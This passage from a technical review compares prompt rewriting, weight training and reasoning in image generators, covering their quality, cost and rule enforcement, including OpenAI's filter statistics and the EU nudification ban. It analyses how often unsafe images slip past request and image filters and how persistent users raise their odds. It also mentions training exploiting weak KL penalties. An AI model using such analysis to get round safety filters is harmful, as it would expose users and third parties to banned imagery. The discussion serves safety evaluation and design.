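If a rewriter gets better pictures from a generator, a developer can use those pictures to train the generator itself. The simplest way is to draw images from the rewritten prompts, pair them with the users' original prompts, and run ordinary training on the pairs. CRAFT did something similar with a small set of selected images. If this worked perfectly, the new weights $\theta'$ would satisfy

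$$G_{\theta'}(x \mid p) = \sum_{p'} \rho(p' \mid p)\, G_\theta(x \mid p')$$

The new generator would produce from the plain prompt exactly what the old one produced from the rewritten prompt. Like rewriting, this could not achieve a higher success rate than the old generator has with the best wording.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with one that needs no finished images. They use two copies of the generator. The student receives the original prompt $p$, and the teacher receives the rewritten prompt $p^+$. The student starts from noise and draws a picture in a few steps. At each step $k$, both copies predict the velocity for the student's unfinished picture $x_k$, and training moves the student's prediction toward the teacher's:

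$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k^2\, \big\| v_\theta(x_k, p) - v_{\bar\theta}(x_k, p^+) \big\|^2$$

$K$ is the number of steps and $h_k$ is the size of step $k$. The teacher's weights, $\bar\theta$, are a slowly moving average of the student's. Because the student works on its own unfinished pictures, the teacher can correct the student's actual mistakes, which never appear in training on finished images.

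With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, the GenEval scores were:

| Generator | Original prompt | Rewriter at every request | Trained on the rewriter's images | Trained with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Z-Image | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Training on images gave the first two generators most of the rewriter's benefit but gave Z-Image-Turbo little of it. Training with the teacher beat the rewriter on all three. The difference on Z-Image was much larger with a weaker, 7-billion-parameter rewriter, which reached 0.68 while the trained generator reached 0.78.

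The student beats its source by ten points, so it must be learning more than the rewriter's effect. One reason may be that the teacher improves along with the student, since freezing the teacher led to a lower final score. The training prompts also came from the training sets of GenEval and GenEval 2, so the generator, unlike the rewriter, was trained on the kind of prompt used in the test. Training on GenEval's prompts alone transferred poorly to GenEval 2. But the effect is partly general, since the method also raised Z-Image's score on T2I-CompBench++, which was not used in training, from 0.53 to 0.58.

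*HPSD* (2026) applies the same approach to video, giving the teacher both a rewritten prompt and a high-quality first frame. EraseFlow does something similar to enforce bans, training a generator to respond to the prompt "nudity" with what it would draw for "fully dressed".

The clearest benefit of this training is speed. Z-Image-Turbo still took 0.88 seconds per image afterward, compared with 8.5 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter rewriter. The developer can also check the rewrites before they affect any user. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check its own rewrites and replace those that had changed a subject or an attribute.

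In exchange, the developer gives up much of the flexibility of a separate rewriter. The method requires access to the weights and a new training run for each generator, while POET's rewriter worked on several generators without retraining. Changing how the system expands prompts also requires retraining. With a separate rewriter, a service can also show users what was added to their prompts and let them delete it. For "a girl reading under a tree", the additions might be evening light and a red dress. After training, the generator may favour evening light and red dresses without adding any text that the user could delete.

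## Models that reason before drawing

Some newer models rewrite the prompt themselves, describing what the picture should contain before they draw it. An operator using such a model may no longer need a separate rewriter to improve pictures or enforce rules.

Take the prompt "a shelf held five mugs, and two fell off; show the shelf now". A reasoning model first works out that three mugs remain, then sums up its conclusion in a refined prompt, such as "a shelf with exactly three mugs". Write $s$ for the working and $p'$ for the refined prompt, which together make up the reasoning trace. Developers can then pass text to the part that draws in two ways:

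$$x \sim G_\theta(x \mid p') \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \sim G_\theta(x \mid p, s, p')$$

On the left, the model acts as an ordinary prompt rewriter. On the right, the image part also receives the original prompt and the reasoning, which includes the five mugs and the two that fell.

### Three designs

#### A separate reasoner

*Unified Thinker* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for reasoning and generation. The reasoner is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the generator is Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model from Alibaba. The reasoner identifies the task, works out anything the request leaves implicit, such as the answer to a sum or how a scene would look an hour later, and writes a prompt for the generator. For edits, the prompt describes only the changes, so that the generator leaves the rest of the picture alone.

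Zhou and colleagues first trained both models on about 40,000 examples, with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The reasoner learned to write the traces, and the generator learned to draw from the final prompts. They then applied GRPO in two phases. In the first, they kept the generator fixed and trained the reasoner on scores for the images drawn from the reasoner's traces. In the second, they trained the generator to follow the plans more faithfully.

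They kept the reasoner as a separate rewriter and had it learn from the generator's pictures because they expected problems with both alternatives. Building reasoning into the generator makes it harder to upgrade either part, and they argue that it can also reduce image quality. A reasoner that has never learned from the generator's pictures may write a correct plan that the generator cannot draw. They report that the trained reasoner also helped other generators, as POET's rewriter did. The reasoner improved results most on requests that required reasoning and only modestly on ordinary ones.

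#### A language model coupled to an image decoder

Qwen-Image, the text-to-image relative of Qwen-Image-Edit, uses a language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as its text encoder. Qwen2.5-VL can answer questions about a prompt, but Qwen-Image normally uses it only to encode the prompt for the image decoder, the part that removes the noise. In *Think-Then-Generate* (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the encoder first reasons about the request and writes a refined prompt, then encodes that prompt for the decoder.

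For a prompt about the holiday that celebrates the birth of Jesus, plain Qwen-Image may draw Jesus, while the trained version draws a Christmas celebration. When asked to show an ice cream after time in the sun, a trained editing version draws it melting, but the untrained editor only adds sunlight.

Kou and colleagues first trained the encoder on 7,000 prompts that require world knowledge, with reasoning and refined prompts written by Gemini 2.5. This training risked changing the numbers that the encoder sends to the decoder. They plotted the encoder's outputs from before and after training on a two-dimensional map, and the two sets overlapped. Such a map can hide small shifts, but the generated pictures remained coherent.

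They then trained both parts with a version of GRPO that samples several traces per prompt and several images per trace. Suppose one trace leads to four images that score 3, 3, 2 and 0. The encoder's reward for that trace is the average, 2, which they compare with the averages for other traces. To train the decoder, they compare the four images with one another. Averaging reduces the encoder's reward for a poor trace that happens to produce one good image. The encoder's reward covers only whether the images match the meaning of the request, while the decoder's also covers appearance and physical consistency.

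On WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that depend on cultural or scientific knowledge, Qwen-Image scored 0.61. Instructing the encoder to reason raised the score to 0.65 without any training. Training it on the 7,000 examples raised the score to 0.74, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.79. The decoder did not change until reinforcement learning, so 0.13 of the 0.18 gain came from better text.

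The final score is close to the 0.80 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the gap is wider on T2I-ReasonBench, which includes idioms and scientific reasoning. Accuracy there rose from 57.8% to 68.3%, against 78.7% for GPT-4o. ThinkGen also couples a language model to an image decoder, but its developers train the two parts alternately.

#### One unified model

BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, uses a single network to read and write text and to produce images. When it reasons before drawing, the prompt and the whole reasoning trace stay in its context, so it can use both while producing the image.

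A unified model can draw without reasoning first. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, a unified model with more than 80 billion parameters, has an Instruct checkpoint that reasons about the prompt and rewrites it. Its base checkpoint draws from the prompt as written, so users have as much reason to add a rewriter as users of FLUX.1-dev do. In Kou and colleagues' comparison, HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 0.58 on WISE, below plain Qwen-Image, while the smaller BAGEL scored 0.70 with reasoning.

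### UniGRPO: training the reasoning and the drawing together

PromptRL trained a separate rewriter and generator on a shared reward. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, do the same inside one model, BAGEL. They treat the trace and the picture as one long sequence of decisions, in which each word is a decision and so is each denoising step. The reward arrives only when the picture is finished. For each prompt, BAGEL writes a group of traces and draws an image from each, and every word and trained step gets its image's advantage. The objective adds the two kinds of GRPO together:

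$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{image}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

They also changed two parts of the usual method for images. The first change was to leave out classifier-free guidance during training. Guidance needs two predictions at each denoising step, and at least three for edits, which takes a lot of computation if a model writes and draws several times in one conversation. Training without it gave equal or better results, even though they used guidance during testing.

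The other change concerns the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single denoising step, the usual KL penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the velocities predicted by the model in training and by the frozen copy, and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the added noise. If the noise is four times stronger at one step than at another, the same change in velocity costs only a sixteenth as much there. The model can exploit these weakly guarded steps. In Liu and colleagues' test, the usual penalty left grid-like marks on the pictures within 250 updates, and having no penalty led to unnatural, oversaturated textures. They dropped the division by $\sigma_t^2$, so that a change costs the same at every step, and the pictures stayed realistic.

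Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on selected examples before reinforcement learning. They then compared several ways of continuing training from that checkpoint, all with a reward for matching the prompt. Their own text-alignment test has 150 prompts, and a vision-language model checks each image against a list of points.

| Training | Text alignment, no reasoning | Text alignment, reasoning | GenEval, no reasoning | GenEval, reasoning |
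|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL as released | 68.1% | 71.3% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned | 74.9% | 77.7% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO on the drawing | 81.1% | 82.1% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO on the reasoning | – | 80.8% | – | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, then UniGRPO on both | – | 83.8% | – | 0.90 |

Reasoning improved text alignment in every pair, by one to three points. On GenEval, it raised the released model's score by one point but lowered scores by one or two points after further training. GenEval's prompts specify exactly what to draw, so there is little to work out, and BAGEL's developers trained its reasoning mainly for questions of knowledge. Liu and colleagues scored UniGRPO only with reasoning, so its 0.90 does not show how much the trained model still depends on its reasoning trace. The best score without reasoning was 0.88.

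The table also allows an unusually clean comparison between training the text and training the drawing, because both runs started from the same fine-tuned model with reasoning and used the same reward. Training only the text added 3 points to text alignment and 6 to GenEval, while training only the drawing added 4 points to each, so neither was clearly better. Training both added 6 and 8 points, more than either alone.

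The published traces contain little reasoning. Given a request for six cups in two rows of three, seen from above, the model restates the request and adds that the scene needs no alterations, which would make more sense for an edit. The useful part is the refined prompt that follows, which specifies exactly six identical cups, evenly spaced, in two rows. Liu and colleagues describe the trained traces as purposeful, but in these examples the model behaves much like a prompt rewriter. They acknowledge that rewarding only the finished picture is a weakness, because a good picture earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it was sound or poor.

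### UReason: the same plan with and without its context

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open unified models, including BAGEL, draw better when they see only their refined prompt. Its benchmark has 2,000 tasks in which the prompt does not directly state what to draw, so the model has to work it out. People wrote 500 of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro helped produce variations, which people then checked.

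The tasks come in five kinds. In code tasks, the model is given program code and must draw the picture the code would display. Arithmetic tasks change the number of objects during a story, as with the mugs. Spatial tasks rearrange objects, such as by swapping two of them, and attribute tasks change what an object looks like, such as by taking off a character's hat. Text tasks require writing that the model has to derive, such as the second and fourth letters of a word.

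Each model drew under three conditions. In direct generation, it drew from the prompt without writing any reasoning. In reasoning-guided generation, it wrote a trace and then drew with the prompt and the full trace in context. For the third condition, Yang and colleagues took the refined prompt from that trace, discarded everything else, and had the same model draw from it alone. This gave the model no new information, so if its image part followed the plan reliably, it should have scored about the same with and without the rest of the context.

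Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, judged whether each image met the criterion written for its task, such as an exact number of objects. The main results cover 500 of the tasks, and this subset showed the same trends as the full set.

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and full trace | Refined prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| SRUM | 6.2% | 16.6% | 59.8% |
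| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 6.2% | 14.4% | 51.8% |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4% | 15.4% | 51.4% |
| UniCoT | 8.2% | 22.0% | 48.6% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

Every model scored higher when it reasoned before drawing, and gained more when it then discarded the context and drew from its refined prompt alone. BAGEL's score rose by 11 points with reasoning and by another 45 when it discarded the context, so its reasoning must have been right far more often than was apparent from its pictures. Discarding the context added less for T2I-R1 (19 points) and UniMoE2 (8 points). Several of the eight models are versions of BAGEL, so they are not eight independent tests.

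BAGEL's results by kind of task suggest what goes wrong:

| Kind of task | Prompt only | Prompt and full trace | Refined prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Arithmetic | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| Spatial | 3% | 15% | 58% |
| Attribute | 6% | 19% | 60% |
| Text | 9% | 11% | 86% |

The difference is largest when the image must contain text. If the task is to write two letters of a longer word, the context contains the whole word and probably some discussion of its other letters, any of which could end up in the picture, while the refined prompt contains only those two letters. Yang and colleagues examined the models' errors and which parts of the context they attended to while drawing, and concluded that this extra text interferes. A long reasoning trace is also unlike the captions image models usually learn from, so the unfamiliar format may cause part of the difference.

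### Does rewriting need its own step?

UReason is strong evidence for rewriting prompts in a separate step, at least in models like BAGEL, but not for using a separate model to do it. BAGEL wrote the refined prompts itself and drew well from them when the rest of the context was removed. Unified Thinker and Think-Then-Generate already separate the two steps, since their image generators receive the refined prompt without the reasoning that produced it.

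The size of the effect depends on the prompts. UReason's tasks mention many things that should not appear in the picture. WISE prompts also require inference but seem to contain fewer distractions. UniCoT scored 0.75 on WISE in Kou and colleagues' comparison, but only 22.0% on UReason with its trace in context. For an ordinary request, the original prompt can also serve as a backup. If the refined prompt leaves out a detail such as matching pyjamas, as one small rewriter did in Huang and colleagues' examples, an image part that still receives the original prompt may draw it anyway. This would seldom raise a score on UReason, because each task has one criterion and the refined prompt usually covers it.

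Better training might also teach the image part of the model to ignore the reasoning. UniGRPO rewards pictures drawn with the full reasoning trace in context, which should push BAGEL to do this. Liu and colleagues did not compare these pictures with ones drawn from the refined prompt alone, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

None of this necessarily applies to closed models. Yang and colleagues left out systems such as Google's Nano Banana Pro because they could not tell whether these were single unified models. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* that OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 without saying whether it used diffusion, generated images piece by piece as language models generate text, or combined the two. Such a product may already discard its reasoning before it draws, which would give users the benefit of a separate rewriting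 step without showing them one. An outsider can paste a refined prompt into a new conversation, but the product may rewrite that prompt too.

For image quality, a good reasoning model can replace a separate rewriter if it draws from a clean prompt. A separate rewriter is still useful for generators that do not reason, and it can be a much stronger language model than the one inside an open image model. Lin and colleagues' tests on Z-Image showed how much a stronger rewriter can help.

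### Reasoning as a way to enforce rules

Like UReason's tasks, a prompt for a banned image describes things that should not appear in the picture. A unified model might read an explicit request, decide on a clothed version of the scene and write a safe refined prompt. If the original request stays in context, it may still influence the picture. UReason has no unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen, but it gives developers a good reason to test for it before relying on a safe-looking trace.

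#### Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0

ChatGPT Images 2.0 offers an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before drawing. OpenAI tested both in April 2026 with 3,112 prompts written to produce images that break its rules, across categories such as violence and sexual content. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters well. A grading model judged ten times whether each image broke the rules, and OpenAI used the consensus.

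OpenAI then checked which of the violating images its filters would have stopped. One filter examines the request, and another examines the finished picture.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the request filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
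| Of these, caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Before filtering, thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as the other mode. OpenAI credits its training, which teaches the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, as a safety rewriter does. But the two modes also differ in tool use and amount of reasoning, and OpenAI gives no results for a thinking mode without this safety training, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

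After filtering, almost nothing remains of the difference. The share of images that would reach a user in violation of the rules is the share that break them multiplied by the share of those that both filters miss:

$$22.0\% \times 3.9\% \approx 0.9\% \qquad\qquad 6.7\% \times 12.5\% \approx 0.8\%$$

Thinking mode cut the share of images that violated the rules before filtering to less than a third, but more than tripled the share of those violations that the filters missed. If it had removed violations at random, the filters would still have missed 3.9% of the rest, leaving about 0.3% of images unsafe. Instead, it mostly removed violations that the filters would have caught anyway, because blatant requests are easy for both a reasoning model and a filter to detect. The request filter caught fewer than half of the violations that remained in thinking mode, indicating that more of them came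 from requests that looked harmless.

Grading errors could also narrow the gap between the two modes. If the grader wrongly marked a few acceptable images in every thousand as unsafe, the filters would rightly let them through, and OpenAI would count them as misses in both modes. The counts of missed images are also small, with only 27 in instant mode. Chance could easily move that mode's rate by a third in either direction, so the test cannot show which mode is safer after filtering.

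The same difficulty would apply to a separate safety rewriter placed before thinking mode. It would reduce the final rate only by changing requests that the reasoner and both filters miss, and another rewriter working from the text alone seems unlikely to do that often.

Thinking mode does help users, because a blocked image leaves them with nothing. Before filtering, 93.3% of the test images were acceptable in thinking mode, compared with 78.0% in instant mode. The share that users would receive could be lower, since filters also block some harmless pictures, and OpenAI gives no figure for these. It also did not measure how much of the original request the safe versions kept. An operator without reliable filters would benefit much more from the reasoner's training, because users would then see all the unacceptable images, which made up 22.0% of the total in instant mode and 6.7% in thinking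 mode.

#### Results by category in ChatGPT Images 2.5

The 2.0 results combine all kinds of violation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, separates them. It covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and sorts the results into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images that would have reached the user. For Sunburst, the results were:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
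|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

In most categories, at least about three quarters of the prompts led to a safe image. Sexual content was the exception, with nine in ten attempts blocked. One likely reason is that, as with safety rewriters, many sexual requests have no safe version that still gives users what they want. OpenAI may also block sexual requests more strictly, before the image model can make them safe. The results count both cases as blocked, so they don't show which is more common. They also don't separate thinking mode from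 instant mode.

Sexual content had one of the lower rates of unsafe images, even though the model rarely produced a safe alternative. Wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe images, although 86.9% of its prompts led to safe ones. Wrongdoing is presumably harder for a filter to detect than nudity, because whether a picture assists wrongdoing often depends on its purpose or on details in its text.

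In the same test, the overall unsafe rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0, 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare. None of the differences was statistically significant. Some categories were also small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, so the fall from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst would be from four images to one. The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is also higher than either mode's rate in the April test, which shows how much the result depends on the prompts.

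A persistent user may still succeed even when the rate is low. If each attempt at a sexual image had an independent 0.52% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 41% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can act against the account. OpenAI, for example, reviews conversations afterward for biological misuse and suspends some users.

OpenAI moved on to Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Ordinary requests break the rules far less often than the test prompts do, but if one image in a million was unsafe and got through, people would still receive 4,000 unsafe images a week.

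#### Rules about knowledge

A model that can reason and write legible text can break rules that hardly mattered for older generators. OpenAI had Images 2.0 draw items such as infographics about making dangerous biological substances and asked a bioweapons expert to examine them. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore applied the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability. These include a separate policy for images, which its safety model enforces on everything users submit and everything the system draws.

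For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests written for language models. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological precautions anyway. Because the reasoning is in the picture, a filter that looks for nudity or blood would not detect the danger. The filter has to read the text in the picture and assess what it would help someone do.

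#### Rewriting and blocking in other companies' models

Other companies' models also differ in how much they rely on changing requests or blocking them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On T2ISafety, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. According to the report, Nano Banana Pro often modifies the prompt to produce a milder picture, while Seedream either blocks the request or draws it. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture tended to be highly toxic or disturbing.

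The 12-point difference cannot measure the value of rewriting, because the two models also differ in their training and filters. Nearly half of Nano Banana Pro's results were still unsafe, which shows how unreliable rewriting can be. But when a rewriter removes only some of the gore from a request, the picture may be milder than the user wanted even if it still breaks the rules, whereas a filter that misses the request sends the unchanged prompt to the generator.

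## What each approach costs and how fast a rule can be changed

An operator pays for training once, however many images the model then generates. A separate rewriter adds a little to the cost of every request and makes the user wait longer. Training should therefore suit a large service whose rules seldom change, while rewriting should suit a small service or one whose rules change often. But changing a generator's weights reportedly takes anywhere from seconds to hundreds of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), so the choice also depends heavily on the method used to change them.

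### What training costs

Farashah and colleagues compared the training times of several safety methods, and Sun and colleagues did the same for preference training on Stable Diffusion XL. The table also includes SafeDiffusion-R1 and the POET rewriter.

| Method | What developers change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by formula | About 2 seconds |
| TEA | Text encoder | About 5 seconds on one A100 |
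| ESD | Denoising network | About 0.7 hours |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder, trained against attacks | About 15 hours |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Denoising network | About 72 GPU-hours on eight MI210s |
| CRAFT | Denoising network, for preferences | About 4 H100-hours |
| SPO | Denoising network, for preferences | About 63 H100-hours |
| Diffusion-DPO | Denoising network, for preferences | About 638 H100-hours |
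| POET | LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter rewriter | Six rounds on 64 H100s |

UCE and TEA can change a model's weights with very little compute. TEA is fast because it trains on 250 pairs of prompts and generates no images during training. AdvUnlearn trains the same part of the generator but also searches for new attack prompts during training, which takes 15 hours. It was no more resistant to attack than TEA in Farashah and colleagues' main test, where 1.4% of attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn and 1.1% against TEA.

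TEA's training takes five seconds, but most of the work comes before and after it. Before training, a developer has to obtain the prompt pairs and choose how strongly to protect harmless prompts. When Farashah and colleagues set that protection too high, the success rate of one set of attacks rose from 1.2% to 11.2%. After training, the developer has to test the result. Farashah and colleagues generated images for 4,703 real user prompts and 5,000 everyday captions, among other tests. If each image took three seconds, those two sets would take about eight hours, nearly 6,000 times as long as the training.

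Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the generator has to produce new images throughout training. Kumar and colleagues report that training SafeDiffusion-R1 took "approximately 72 GPU hours on 8 GPUs", which could mean nine hours of running time or three days. A developer may also need several runs, since one choice of safe descriptions severely lowered the model's GenEval score. Wang and colleagues found that PromptRL's joint training roughly halves the number of rollouts, but each rollout still requires generating a full image.

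The size of the generator matters too. Diffusion-DPO took about 81 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 638 on Stable Diffusion XL.

Training a rewriter is not necessarily cheaper than training a generator. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, each day on POET's 64 GPUs would cost $4,608. Spending more would not have helped much, because Chen and colleagues found that image quality and looks began to decline after the sixth round. POET's rewriter worked with generators it had not trained with, so an operator can spread its cost over several generators or keep using the rewriter after an upgrade. Developers usually have to repeat weight training for each generator. TEA is a partial exception, since FLUX.1-dev could use encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

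### What each image costs

UCE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and TEA do not slow image generation once training is over. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE steer the denoising steps instead. They need no training, but each image takes about 1.5 times as long to generate. GLoCE adds small modules that act only when they detect an erased concept. Setting them up takes two minutes, and they make generating each image about 20% slower.

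A rewriter's delay depends on how much it writes, because a language model produces text one token at a time. POET's rewrites grew longer with each round of training. One prompt, "city skyline in visual novel", went from five words to 39. Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter rewriter added 7.6 seconds to each image, far more than the unusually fast Z-Image-Turbo took to generate it. The same delay would make a 30-second generation only a quarter longer. Methods that check the image and redraw it take even longer, because they also spend time on every rejected picture.

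A smaller rewriter can save much of this, and POET lost little on GenEval with one.

### When training becomes cheaper

If training and rewriting gave equally good images, training would become cheaper after

$$N = \frac{\text{training cost}}{\text{rewriting cost per image}}$$

images. CRAFT is a natural example because its training can replace part of a rewriter's work.

Prices differ between providers, so the calculation assumes round figures. An H100 costs $3 an hour. A hosted language model costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $2 per million it writes. Each rewrite reads 500 tokens, mostly the operator's instructions, and writes 150. That costs $0.00025 for reading and $0.00030 for writing, a total of $0.00055 per image.

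CRAFT's reported 4 hours cover only the final fine-tuning. Before that, a language model writes 40,000 new prompts and the generator draws about 50,000 images. At an assumed five seconds each, the images take 69 hours, and scoring them might take another three. The 76 hours cost about $229 and the 40,000 rewrites $22, for a total of about $250. This gives

$$N = \frac{250}{0.00055} \approx 455{,}000 \text{ images}$$

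The estimate also assumes that each rewrite serves one image, that the developer trains only once, and that staff and testing cost nothing. The next table shows the estimate with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Training cost | Rewriting cost per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | $0.00055 | 455,000 |
| Count only CRAFT's 4 hours of fine-tuning | $12 | $0.00055 | 22,000 |
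| Use Diffusion-DPO, with its existing data | $1,914 | $0.00055 | 3.5 million |
| Add $10,000 for staff and testing | $10,250 | $0.00055 | 18.6 million |
| Use each rewrite for four images | $250 | $0.00014 | 1.8 million |
| Pay ten times as much for tokens | $450 | $0.0055 | 82,000 |
| Run the rewriter on an H100 for 7.6 seconds per prompt | $482 | $0.0063 | 76,000 |

Training also takes more computation in the last two rows, because CRAFT uses the rewriter to prepare its data. Lin and colleagues measured the 7.6-second delay, but a busy service could reduce the average time per prompt by handling many prompts at once.

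Staff and testing make up more of the cost of training than computing does. A service that draws 1,000 images a day would need 15 months to recover $250 for computing alone, but 51 years to recover $10,250 with staff and testing included. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI's users create, recovering those sums would take about 70 seconds and 47 minutes. The cost of training hardly matters to a company of that size, so its choice depends on quality, delay and how often the rules change. Each retraining adds the cost again, so an operator that spent $10,250 on a new version every month would need to draw 18.6 million images a month to break even.

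The weakest assumption is that the images are equally good. CRAFT barely improved GenEval scores, so an operator that uses a rewriter to get counts and positions right could not simply replace it with CRAFT. Training on the rewriter's results, as Lin and colleagues did, would be a better comparison for that operator.

### What the EU ban on nudification apps covers

Nudification apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude picture of them. The EU banned these apps with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement in early May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reported. Three new provisions in Article 5, the AI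 Act's list of prohibited practices, have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

The ban covers sexual or intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the May agreement prohibits anyone from putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system other than for private purposes.

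For the operator of a general image generator, compliance depends on what counts as "reasonable". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Courts and authorities can look to the regulation's recitals, which give lawmakers' reasons for it but are not binding on their own, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. An operator that guesses wrong could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), and national authorities can also take its product off the market.

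The 131 days between publication and 2 December gave operators enough time for any of the training runs above. Speed matters more from now on, when users find ways around a safeguard or a regulator decides it is too weak.

### One rule in four places

A generator cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented. An operator will therefore probably need a broader rule of its own, such as "no nude or sexual pictures of real people, and none of children". It could put that rule in any of four places:

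| Place | What to change | What to retest | How to release it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The text that tells the rewriter what to do | Banned requests and similar harmless ones | Replace the text | Restore the old text |
| Trained rewriter | Its training examples or scores, then its weights | The same requests, and faithfulness on ordinary prompts | Load the new rewriter | Load the old rewriter |
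| Generator's weights | The training prompts, then the weights | The same requests, attacks, and image quality in general | Replace the generator on every server | Load the old weights and repeat any later training |
| Output filter | Its threshold, written policy or training images | Banned images it misses and harmless ones it blocks | Replace the filter | Restore the old filter |

An operator could write, test and release a new instruction within a day. The instruction should tell the rewriter to refuse, since no safe picture gives the user what they want. The rewriter also has to see the uploaded photo, because "take off the coat" is harmless only if the person is wearing something underneath. A longer instruction costs more on every request. At the prices assumed above, 300 extra tokens would add $0.00015 per image, or $600,000 a week for 4 billion images, though providers often charge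 less for repeated text.

Training the rewriter may make it apply the rule more consistently, but the operator first has to produce examples. Jeon and colleagues used 3,390. With POET's method, one round would require generating 50,000 images, and adding safety as another criterion would require 200,000 more verdicts from the judge.

TEA makes changing the generator's weights much faster, but the rule is still hard to state. TEA erases nudity in general, so the generator could no longer make life drawings of imaginary people, which the ban does not cover. TEA can also erase named celebrities, but a victim of nudification may be a classmate whose face comes from an uploaded photo. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on text prompts, not on edits to photos, so its low attack rates are weak evidence that it would stop a nudification app, where much of the information for the image comes from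 the photo.

An operator can easily undo a change to the weights if they still have the old version and have not trained the generator further. If they have since trained the edited generator to draw better hands, restoring the old weights also removes that improvement. A safety LoRA stored as a separate file avoids this problem, because the operator can remove it without changing the other weights.

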